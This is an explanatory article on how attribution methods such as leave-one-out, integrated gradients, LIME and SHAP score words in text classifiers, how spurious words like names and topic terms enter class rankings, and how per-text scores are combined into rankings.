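# Ranking the words a text classifier relies on, and the words that mislead

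## Text classifiers, word scores and misleading words

A text classifier is a computer program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and social media companies use them to find abusive posts for human moderators. Other classifiers decide whether a film review is favourable, or guess a writer's native language from their English writing. People who build or audit these programs often want to know which words drive the results, and the usual answer is a ranked list of words for each class. Many of these lists contain odd entries. "Football" may appear near the top of the list for abuse, or a film director's surname near the top of the list for praise. An odd entry sometimes reveals a flaw in the classifier and sometimes results only from the method used to compute the list.

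### From text to a class

The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens to compute a number for each class, called the class score, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. With two classes, a single score s is enough, and the probability of the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is one half when s is zero and approaches one as s grows.

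Developers train a text classifier on example texts instead of writing its rules by hand. Each text has a training label, which records the right answer. The label may come from an annotator who marked a tweet as abusive, or from a reviewer's star rating. A learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A label records which class a text belongs to but not why, so any word that appears more often in one class can help the model match the labels, whatever the reason for the pattern.

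A linear classifier on a bag of words is the easiest model to inspect. A bag of words counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text and ignores word order. The classifier has one weight per word. It multiplies each weight by the word's count and adds up the products, plus a constant, to get the class score.

Raw counts give large values to words like "the", which turn up everywhere. A common correction, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), multiplies a word's frequency in the text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in only one, so its factor is 1.57 (using base-10 logarithms), while "good" occurs in all of them, so its factor is zero.

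Suppose a text classifier trained on 1,000 film reviews has the invented weights below and a constant of zero. A positive weight counts towards the class "favourable". The text to classify is "A dull film by Spielberg".

| Word | Reviews with the word | TF-IDF value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 0.00 | +0.3 | 0.00 |
| dull | 50 | 1.30 | −1.5 | −1.95 |
| film | 500 | 0.30 | +0.4 | +0.12 |
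| by | 800 | 0.10 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
| Spielberg | 10 | 2.00 | +1.2 | +2.40 |

The contributions add up to 0.59, which gives a probability of 64% that the review is favourable. "Dull" has the largest weight, but the director's name, "Spielberg", is rarer, so it has a higher value and contributes more than "dull" does. Ranking the words by weight would put "dull" above "Spielberg", and ranking them by contribution to this text would reverse the order.

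Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, fitted a bag-of-words classifier to film reviews and found that it classified "Really good movie" as negative. The word "good" had a weight of only +0.231, while "movie" had a weight of −0.236 because it tended to appear in reviews with low ratings in that dataset, and "film" in reviews with high ones. In Kindle book reviews, "free" had a weight of −1.41 because it often occurred in complaints such as "This was a free book that sounded boring to me", where "boring" expresses the criticism.

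In a linear model, a misleading word is visible in the table of word scores. A transformer, the neural network design behind current language models, has no such table. Developers usually take a transformer already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on labelled examples, a step known as fine-tuning. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers and recalculates that list in each layer using the lists of the other tokens. The numbers it stores for the token "good" are only the starting point, and their effect on the output depends on the rest of the text, including whether "not" came before.

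*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the loss of interpretability with school grades. A linear model predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Its slope of 0.77 means that one more point in Portuguese goes with a predicted 0.77 more in mathematics. A three-layer neural network with access to all the recorded attributes cut the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights are harder to interpret. A large weight might raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

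For such models, researchers need an additional method to compute word scores. An attribution score measures how much one token in one text contributed to the model's output for a class. Combining these scores over many texts yields a class ranking, a list of the words with the highest combined scores for that class.

### Three questions put to one list

Someone may read a class ranking to learn what the model uses, how the classes differ in this dataset, or how they differ in the world. These three questions can have different answers, and a list of words alone doesn't show which one it answers.

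Word counts can show how the classes in a dataset differ, without a model. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance. This ranking describes the texts, but a classifier trained on them may use the same words or only a few of them.

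Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how attribution scores that describe a model can differ from scores that describe its dataset. Using health survey records of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. They left out body mass index, then calculated its attribution score in two ways. The score was zero when the calculation broke the correlations between features, but not when it preserved them, because body mass index is correlated with features the model used. Similarly, a review classifier that has learned only "Spielberg" could appear to rely on "Jaws" if the two words often occur together.

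Each calculation is valid for a different purpose. In a second experiment, on loan applications, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the scores that ignore the ties, so a rejected applicant would want those scores. In a third experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The scores that account for the ties recovered more of the 40, which makes them the better choice for a biologist looking for those genes. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) takes this approach further. It estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions alone, without access to the model, so its scores can only be true to the data.

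Drawing conclusions about the world from a dataset also requires assuming that the sample resembles the world. That assumption fails badly for the most widely used abuse dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, a collection of 16,165 tweets. Its creators had searched Twitter for words likely to accompany abuse. More than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones came from a single account, so a list of the words that mark racism in this collection largely describes one person's habits. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretable models often conflates auditing a model with learning about the world. They add that even a sound inference from model to world shows only associations, unless the researcher makes further assumptions about causes.

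### Confounds and shortcuts

A lexical confound is a word that correlates with a label because of how the texts were collected, who wrote them or what they discuss, rather than because it expresses what the label names. Whether a word is a confound depends on the task. "Sweden" is a confound for a program that should recognise Swedish speakers by their style, but good evidence for a program that sorts posts by the country they discuss.

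The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates unwanted correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Steven Spielberg's films tend to get good reviews, so a larger and fairer sample of reviews would not remove the link between his name and praise. The link between the word "football" and abuse in tweets comes mostly from sampling, so a fairer sample would largely remove it.

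*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) compares several definitions of a spurious correlation. Under one, a correlation is spurious when there is no good reason for it, as with "cat" and "sleeping", which go with the label "contradiction" in a well-known dataset of sentence pairs. But "amazing" also misleads a model when the writer is sarcastic or puts "not" in front of it, so some researchers treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. That definition seems too broad for judging word lists, since it would leave no good words on them. The narrower definition depends on human judgement, which appears to be fairly consistent. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), two annotators who sorted words into genuine and spurious agreed on about 96% of them.

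Three kinds of word cause most of the trouble.

Very common words, or stop words, carry little content by themselves. In *Topics to Avoid*, Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019) listed the words most typical of English Reddit posts by native speakers of German, and "also" came after "merkel", "bavaria" and "berlin". This could be noise, or it could be a habit carried over from the German word "also", which means "so", and such a habit would be real evidence of a German writer. Kumar and colleagues regard prepositions and determiners as good evidence in this task, since non-native speakers struggle with them. There is much less reason to use stop words to judge whether a review is favourable, yet *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites sentiment classifiers that used the distribution of stop words instead of meaningful content.

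Misleading names are easier to spot. In Wang and Culotta's film-review classifier, "spielberg" had a high positive weight, while "seagal", the surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, counted more heavily against a film than "failure" did. Neural models pick up the same associations. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) found that "Spielberg" aligned with genuine words of praise. Names can do more harm in abuse detection. Wiegand and colleagues found that common Arabic personal names such as Azan and Nahid correlated strongly with abuse in a dataset of Facebook comments.

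The remaining kind is words from a topic that merely appears alongside the class. In the collection of 16,165 tweets, the word most strongly associated with abuse was "commentator", and "football" and "announcer" were also in the top four. The collection contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators and hardly any ordinary talk about the sport.

### A faulty model or a faulty explanation

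A confound in the data becomes a shortcut when the trained model relies on it to predict the label. The model relies on a word if its output changes when someone changes the word and keeps the rest of the text as fixed as possible. A high attribution score does not establish reliance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and says that mistaking these for causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), a score of zero also does not necessarily mean that the output is insensitive to the feature.

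When "football" appears in the ranking of words for the abuse class, the model may really rely on it. The explanation is then correct, and the model needs better data or different training. But the model may also make little use of the word, and the scoring method may have ranked it too high. Retraining would then be wasted effort, because the fault is in the explanation and the scoring method needs to change.

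For football, there is evidence that the model is at fault. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the biased collection and ran it on 500 fresh tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but a manual check found that at most 5% were. The experiment did not compare each tweet with a copy that lacked the word, so other sporting vocabulary may have contributed, but the classifier was almost certainly using the topic as a shortcut. Another well-known case of a model at fault is a classifier of newsgroup posts that relied on email headers.

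Stop words often rank too high when a method picks the decisive words in each text and a ranking counts how often it picks each word. If "the" occurs 10,000 times and the method picks it by mistake in 1% of cases, its count is 100. If "dreadful" occurs 40 times and the method correctly picks it every time, its count is only 40, so it ranks lower. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) describes this weakness in a formula that takes the square root of such a count, which leaves the order unchanged.

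Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. For the football classifier, a list full of insults would be more plausible and quite possibly less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

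An explanation can also fail by leaving out a confound. Kumar and colleagues trained a neural network to identify which of ten native languages a writer spoke. It was right 52.5% of the time on posts from forums about Europe, and 25.7% of the time on posts from other forums. They then trained a second version to ignore topics, and listed its most important words in two ways. The list based on attention, the weights the network uses to combine its tokens, contained "the", "in", "to", "of" and other function words, but no place names. The list based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, still contained "greece", "romania", "france" and "finland".

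Masking the 20 most typical words of each language gives some idea of which list is more faithful to the model. The second version's accuracy on the European forums dropped from 48.8% to 38.7%, while the first version's dropped from 52.5% to 32.8%. Kumar and colleagues take the smaller drop as a sign that the training worked. But ten points is a lot for a model that supposedly no longer uses place names. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar mask token. The rest suggests that the list with the place names was more faithful, and that anyone who saw only the attention list would have approved the model too easily.

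## How each word in a single text is scored

Kumar and colleagues took both word lists from the same network, so the lists differed only because the scoring methods did. Most scoring methods measure how the class score changes when a word is removed from the text. These methods can disagree because they replace the word with different things and make the comparison with different sets of other words around it.

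An invented classifier is small enough to check each method by hand. It gives a film review the class score

2·good − 3·(not and good) + 0.5·film

Each word counts as 1 if the text contains it and as 0 if it doesn't. The middle term applies only when "not" and "good" both occur. The classifier labels a text "favourable" if its score is positive. The text "not good film" scores −0.5, which gives a 38% probability that the review is favourable. Deleting one or more words from this text produces seven other texts, including the empty one.

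| Words left in the text | Class score |
|---|---|
| (none) | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| film | +0.5 |
| not good | −1 |
| not film | +0.5 |
| good film | +2.5 |
| not good film | −0.5 |

### Leave-one-out and gradients

Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion, deletes a single word and records the change. If F(x) is the class score of the text x, the attribution score of word i is

F(x) − F(x without i)

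Deleting "good" raises the class score from −0.5 to +0.5, so "good" gets a score of −1. The same calculation gives −3 for "not" and +0.5 for "film".

Leave-one-out can miss words that duplicate each other. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to the class score if a review contains "superb", "wonderful" or both. In a review that contains both, deleting either word alone leaves the class score unchanged, so each word gets zero, although together they add 1.

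The gradient scores a word without deleting it. It is the derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the class score F changes with xᵢ, the number representing word i. In the example, the gradient for "good" is 2 − 3·not, which equals −1 because "not" is present. Gradient times input, xᵢ·∂F/∂xᵢ, multiplies this rate by the word's value. Every word present has the value 1 here, so the result matches leave-one-out. In a linear bag-of-words classifier, the gradient is the word's weight, and gradient times input is the contribution calculated in the first section for "dull" and "Spielberg".

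A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient has one component for each number. Scoring the token means reducing these components to a single number. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) lists the usual options: the average of the components, the sum of their absolute values, their Euclidean length, or their dot product with the embedding, which is called gradient times input. Absolute values and lengths are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports a class from one that counts against it. In one review the paper analyses, all the methods gave "questionable" a large score, but only gradient times input and LIME (described below) made it negative.

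Gradients also fail when the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, even though the input accounts for the whole rise. Similarly, when a classifier is very confident, a small change to any one word may barely affect its output.

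### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along a whole path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, and runs in a straight line to the real text x. The score of word i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. With the empty text as the baseline, all three words of the example grow from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for "good" is then 2 − 3α. It starts at +2 and falls steadily to −1, so its average is +0.5. "Not" gets −1.5 and "film" gets +0.5.

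These scores add up to −0.5, exactly the difference between the classifier's output for the text and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It holds because the total change in output along the path is the sum of the small changes that each input causes. Gradient times input lacks this property, and its scores for the same text add up to −3.5.

In a neural network, each component of an embedding gets its own integrated gradient. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, add these gradients to get one score per token. A sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total of the scores within 5% of its correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and use more points if it is off. They needed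 100 to 1,000 points for a translation system, whose output was highly nonlinear.

The method was also used on a network that predicts what type of answer a question needs. The network correctly treated "how many" as evidence for a numeric answer. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, it treated "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer. This was an early case of the method exposing a name that a network had come to use as a shortcut.

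### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models without gradients. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one text:

1. Delete a random selection of words, and repeat this to produce, for example, 5,000 altered texts.
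2. Run the classifier on each altered text.
3. Give each one the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from the presence or absence of each word, with the closest texts counting most. Its coefficients are the attribution scores.

For text, D is the cosine distance, which here is one minus the square root of the share of distinct words that remain. A text that keeps 81% of its distinct words is at distance 0.1, whichever words they are. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K words in the linear model. They chose these words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refitted their coefficients by least squares. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the standard software now defaults to ridge regression,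 which shrinks coefficients without removing words.

LIME deletes every occurrence of a word at once, so a word that appears five times gets one score, while gradient methods score each occurrence separately.

In the "not good film" example, the coefficient LIME gives "good" depends on σ. If all eight texts count equally, the average class score is 0.75 with "good" and 0.25 without it, and the coefficient is the difference, +0.5. As σ shrinks, the original text and the three texts with one word missing increasingly dominate the fit, and the coefficient moves towards −1.

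Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on the newsgroup classifier mentioned earlier, which separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers also proposed SP-LIME, which chooses a few representative texts to explain.

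### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For text, the players are the words. Adding the words to an empty text one at a time can change the class score at each step. A word's Shapley value is the change it makes, averaged over all possible orders. In the example, "good" comes before "not" in half the orders and adds 2 to the score. In the other half it comes after "not" and subtracts 1, so its Shapley value is +0.5.

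For a text of n words, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other words, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those words come before word i. Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total change, interchangeable words get equal scores, a word that never affects the output gets zero, and the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. In the example with "superb" and "wonderful", each word gets half a point, whereas leave-one-out gives both zero.

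A text of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave a family of such estimates the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Their general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with a different set of weights. An altered text that keeps k of the n words has the weight

(n − 1)/[C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

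where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. For a text of ten words, the weight is 0.1 if one word or nine words remain, but only 0.0014 if five do. LIME gives little weight to texts that have lost most of their words, while Kernel SHAP gives them as much as texts that have lost very few. The weight is infinite for the complete text and the empty one, which forces the linear model to match the classifier exactly on both. LIME has no such constraint. With equal weights in the example, its linear model gives "not good film" a class score of +0.25, when the true one is −0.5.

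Kernel SHAP computes exact Shapley values if it uses every subset of the words, and estimates them if it uses a sample of the subsets. Another approach estimates them by sampling random orders of the words. Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP are faster but work only on neural networks. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the layers, and GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the data.

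In Lundberg and Lee's formula for a linear model with independent features, a word's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value in the text and its average value in the data. In the film-review table of the first section, "film" had a weight of +0.4 and a value of 0.30. Half the reviews contained it, so its average was about 0.15. Its SHAP score is therefore +0.06, half the contribution in the table. The word also gets a score, −0.06, in a review that does not contain it, because its value there is 0, which is below the average.

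### Why "good" changes sign

| Method | not | good | film | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | −1 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gradient times input | −3 | −1 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Shapley values, empty baseline | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Every number in the table is correct. The effect of "good" on the class score is +2 without "not" and −1 with it. Leave-one-out and gradient times input measure the effect in the full text, where "not" is present. Shapley values and integrated gradients average that effect with cases where "not" is absent or only partly present, and the average here is positive. If the classifier had no "not and good" term, all four methods would give "good" +2.

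Which number to use depends on the purpose. An editor who wants to know what happens if "good" is removed should use the −1, because the review would count as favourable without that word. Someone who wants to divide the score of −0.5 among the three words should use the +0.5, because the shares must add up to the score. A reader can't tell from either number that "good" counts as strong praise in the model when no negation is present.

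Changing the baseline can flip the sign of a word's score, even within a single method. If integrated gradients start from "not film" instead of the empty text, "not" stays present along the whole path and "good" scores −1. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, where the output is the product of two features, a new baseline changes their scores from one half each to zero and one. The survey concludes that disagreement between methods reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and other settings.

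Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the interaction is a simple product, but they do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the input of 1, because it is the smaller number at every point on the path. Shapley values divide the output equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

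### Attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it reads a text, so using them as word scores takes almost no extra computation. Each layer has several sets of weights, one per head, and the user has to combine them, usually by taking the average or maximum for each token.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Lopardo and colleagues trace the dispute to a 2019 paper by Jain and Wallace, who found that the weights matched gradient and leave-one-out scores poorly, and that quite different weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights without retraining the rest of the network. They trained complete alternative models instead, and argued that attention can be one explanation among several.

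Lopardo and colleagues then derived formulas for a transformer with one layer. They showed that a token can have a large attention weight but no effect on the output, because the final layer may cancel the token's contribution. Gradient and LIME scores take that layer into account. The result covers only a very simple network, but deeper networks have more layers where this cancellation can happen.

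Attention weights have a more basic limitation for class rankings, because they are never negative and are the same for every class. They can indicate which words the network combined, but not whether those words favoured praise or criticism.

### What takes the place of a missing word

The invented classifier represents an absent word as a zero, but a transformer has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They acknowledge that the all-zero embedding does not correspond to any valid text.

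*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token instead, a placeholder that repeatedly replaces words in some models' training text and that those models learn to fill in. Autoregressive models, which learn to predict the next token and include most current chatbots, have no such trained placeholder. For them, according to the paper, zeros and padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs rather than signs of a missing word.

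*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) compares four baselines for integrated gradients: zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the average embedding. The model is a version of RoBERTa, a transformer trained with mask tokens, that rates how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. Despite the sensible argument for mask tokens, they did slightly but consistently worse than the other baselines in tests that removed or kept the top-scoring words. Fine-tuning on complete texts may have partly erased what the model had learned about the mask token. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros, which also kept the model's output for the baseline close to zero for most text lengths.

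The choice of baseline does not always matter much. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes new token scores for language models, tested them by replacing tokens with zeros and then with padding tokens. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, the new scores kept their position relative to older methods. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites research in which most features of the same input received scores of opposite sign under a zero baseline and an average baseline. A reader therefore needs to know which baseline a study used. Sometimes it is the software's default. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) reports using the default baseline of Captum, a popular attribution library, without describing it further.

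Deletion also creates texts that nobody would write, such as "not film". The classifier's score for such a text may reflect how it handles unnatural wording more than the importance of the missing word. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which require many such texts. Integrated gradients have a similar problem, because a point halfway between a baseline and the embedding of "good" represents no word. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on the classification of financial text, prefers Shapley values for that reason. A variant called discretized integrated gradients keeps its path close to the embeddings of real words, but Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier tests on RoBERTa had found no consistent improvement.

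Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text natural. Mindful Modeler's blog post on large language models, *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, gives an example of replacing one place name with another, and warns that this changes what the score means. If other directors' names replaced "Spielberg" in a review, the score would measure how his name's effect on the classifier differs from theirs. If the classifier treated every director's name as praise, "Spielberg" would score near zero.

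### Probability or class score

A method can explain the raw class score or the probability calculated from it. In the example, "good" and "film" have equal Shapley values of +0.5 when F is the class score. When F is the probability, "film" gets +0.105 and "good" only +0.057. Converting class scores to probabilities flattens large scores. Adding "good" first raises the class score from 0 to 2, but raises the probability only from 50% to 88%. The conversion shrinks the positive effect of "good" more than its negative effect, which lowers the word's average effect.

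For gradients, the conversion multiplies every score in a text by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This doesn't change how the words rank within the text, but the factor falls from 0.25 at a probability of 50% to about 0.01 at 99%. The texts that the model classifies most confidently therefore contribute very little to a sum of scores over many texts.

Researchers differ on whether to explain the probability or the class score. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability, as do Liu and Avci, while *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains the class score. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses the class score for gradient methods and the probability for deletion, so some of the difference between its methods may come from explaining different quantities.

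With more than two classes, a word's score also depends on which classes are compared. *Shapley in Context* normally explains the probability of one class against all the others. To show why a model predicted one class rather than one particular alternative, it explains the difference between their probabilities. A word's Shapley value for that difference is its value for the first class minus its value for the second.

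### Merging pieces of words

Many models split less common words into pieces, but ranking words for a class requires one score per whole word. Aghababaei and colleagues add the scores of a word's pieces, which preserves completeness. For example, their model splits "unmotivated" into three pieces, so the word's score is the sum of those three scores.

Other rules can give very different results. Suppose the three pieces of a name have scores of +0.6, −0.5 and +0.1. Their sum is +0.2, but their maximum is +0.6. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adds only the positive scores when it combines tokens into larger units, which would give +0.7. Both the maximum and the sum of positive scores hide evidence against the class. They also favour words with many pieces, because each extra piece is another chance of a high score. Rare surnames tend to have many pieces,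 so these rules could move names up a ranking for reasons unrelated to the model's decision.

Methods that delete words can avoid the problem by removing all the pieces together. This also avoids testing the model on fragments of words.

The same idea applies to phrases. In Aghababaei and colleagues' model, "not" received most of the score in "are not lazy", so they used a grammar parser to group related words and added up the scores within each group. In the invented example, the Shapley values of "not" and "good" add up to −1, which equals the effect of deleting both words. Their leave-one-out scores add up to −4, because each score includes the full penalty for the combination.

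Before displaying their scores, Aghababaei and colleagues set those that pointed against the overall prediction to zero and hid those below the average. The result is easier to read, but it no longer shows which words counted against the prediction.

### Computing cost and current practice

| Method | Runs of the model for a text of n words | For 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 1 |
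| Gradient, gradient times input | 1, plus a backward pass | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 per point on the path, each with a backward pass | usually 20–300 |
| LIME | 1 per altered text | 5,000 with that many samples |
| Shapley values, sampled | 1 per sampled subset | often hundreds or more |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

A backward pass calculates the gradients. The time also depends on the model's size. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 samples from a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, but ten minutes for each prediction of a large image network.

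Aghababaei and colleagues timed four methods on very short tweets. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, the method behind Deep SHAP, each took about 0.05 seconds per tweet, and integrated gradients took 0.45 seconds. Sequential integrated gradients, which calculates a separate path for each word while keeping the other words fixed, took 4.66 seconds. These differences matter for a class ranking, which needs scores for many texts. At these speeds, 50,000 tweets would take about 40 minutes with GradientSHAP, six hours with integrated gradients and 65 hours with the sequential version.

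Researchers still use the older methods on large language models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies gradient times input, occlusion and LIME-style linear models to six of them. As Mindful Modeler points out, a language model is itself a classifier whose classes are all the tokens it could produce next. To explain its answer to a yes/no question, a researcher can use the log probability of the token "No" as F and score each word of the question. An answer of several tokens needs a separate set of scores for each token, so explaining the answer to a classification prompt that asks for a one-word label takes much less computation.

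The computation required still limits what researchers attempt. Mindful Modeler estimates that Shapley values for one output token take at least a couple of hundred calls to the model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that sampling more subsets can make the calculation computationally demanding for large transformers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) used integrated gradients as its main gradient-based method, but practical difficulties limited its use of Kernel SHAP mostly to qualitative illustrations. Some tools score larger units instead. *TokenShapley* (2025) describes one, ContextCite, that fits a linear model much as LIME does but scores whole sentences, because scoring tokens would take too much computation. A sentence score doesn't show whether "football" or the insult beside it led to a label of abuse.

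Outsiders can't get gradients from commercial models, and often can't get probabilities either. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude provided no probabilities at the time of writing, and some other models gave them only for the most likely tokens. Deletion methods can still work with the chosen label alone, but they lose detail. For "not good film", leave-one-out would show only that deleting either "not" or "good" changes the label to favourable and that deleting "film" doesn't change it. "Not" and "good" would get the same score, and "film" would get zero.

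## How scores are combined into a ranking for each class

A scoring method gives each word in each text its own score. A class ranking needs one score per word, so someone has to choose a formula for combining a word's scores across texts. Depending on the formula, the same scores can put "the" or a rare name at the top.

In an invented example, a classifier correctly identifies the party behind each of 2,000 political speeches, 1,000 from each of two parties. "The" occurs in 900 speeches from each party, and its attribution score for the first party is always 0.01. "Taxes" occurs in 18 speeches from the first party and 2 from the second, and its score is always 0.30. "Keith", a politician's first name, occurs in 3 speeches, all from the first party, and its score is always 0.50.

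| Word | Speeches | Score in each | Sum | Square root of sum | Mean per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,800 | 0.01 | 18.0 | 4.24 | 0.01 |
| taxes | 20 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 2.45 | 0.30 |
| Keith | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

Ranking by the sum puts "the" first, and ranking by the mean puts "Keith" first. "Taxes" is the most informative of the three about the party's politics, but it comes second in every column.

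### Sums and means

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, write both formulas as one:

G(w) = C(w) × Σ |s|

The sum runs over every occurrence of the word w, and |s| is the absolute value of its score there. G(w) is the sum if C(w) is 1, and the mean if C(w) is one divided by the number of occurrences. C(w) can also take a value in between, such as one divided by the square root of the number of occurrences, which would give "taxes" 1.34, "Keith" 0.87 and "the" 0.42.

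The sum measures a word's total effect on the model's output across the collection, and the mean measures its average effect when it occurs. Both are useful, but a large sum can come from 1,800 shifts of 0.01, which may never change a label. A large mean can come from a strong effect in only three speeches, which is little evidence about the other 1,997.

A mean corrects for a word's frequency only if it is taken over that word's own occurrences. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) points out that many common tools instead average the absolute scores over all the training data, and calls the results makeshift. In the example, averaging this way divides every word's sum by 2,000, so "the" stays first.

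Even that mean depends on what counts as an occurrence. LIME often explains a text with only ten words and gives all the others a score of zero. Suppose "the" appears in 1,800 speeches but is in the explanation of only 18, scoring 0.10 each time. Its mean is 0.10 over the 18 speeches but 0.001 over all 1,800. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) counts only the texts where the score isn't zero, which gives a much higher mean to words that a method occasionally picks by mistake.

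Ignoring the signs also lets noise add up. If the 1,800 scores for "the" were pure noise, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, their absolute values would still add up to 18. With the signs kept, random noise of this size would usually give a total close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.42 (0.01 × √1,800). But signed sums can hide words that the model does use. A word that scores +0.30 in 50 texts and −0.30 in another 50 has a signed sum of zero. Adding the positive and negative scores separately keeps such a word, but it also keeps the noise. The positive scores for "the" would add up to 9, still more than the 6 for "taxes".

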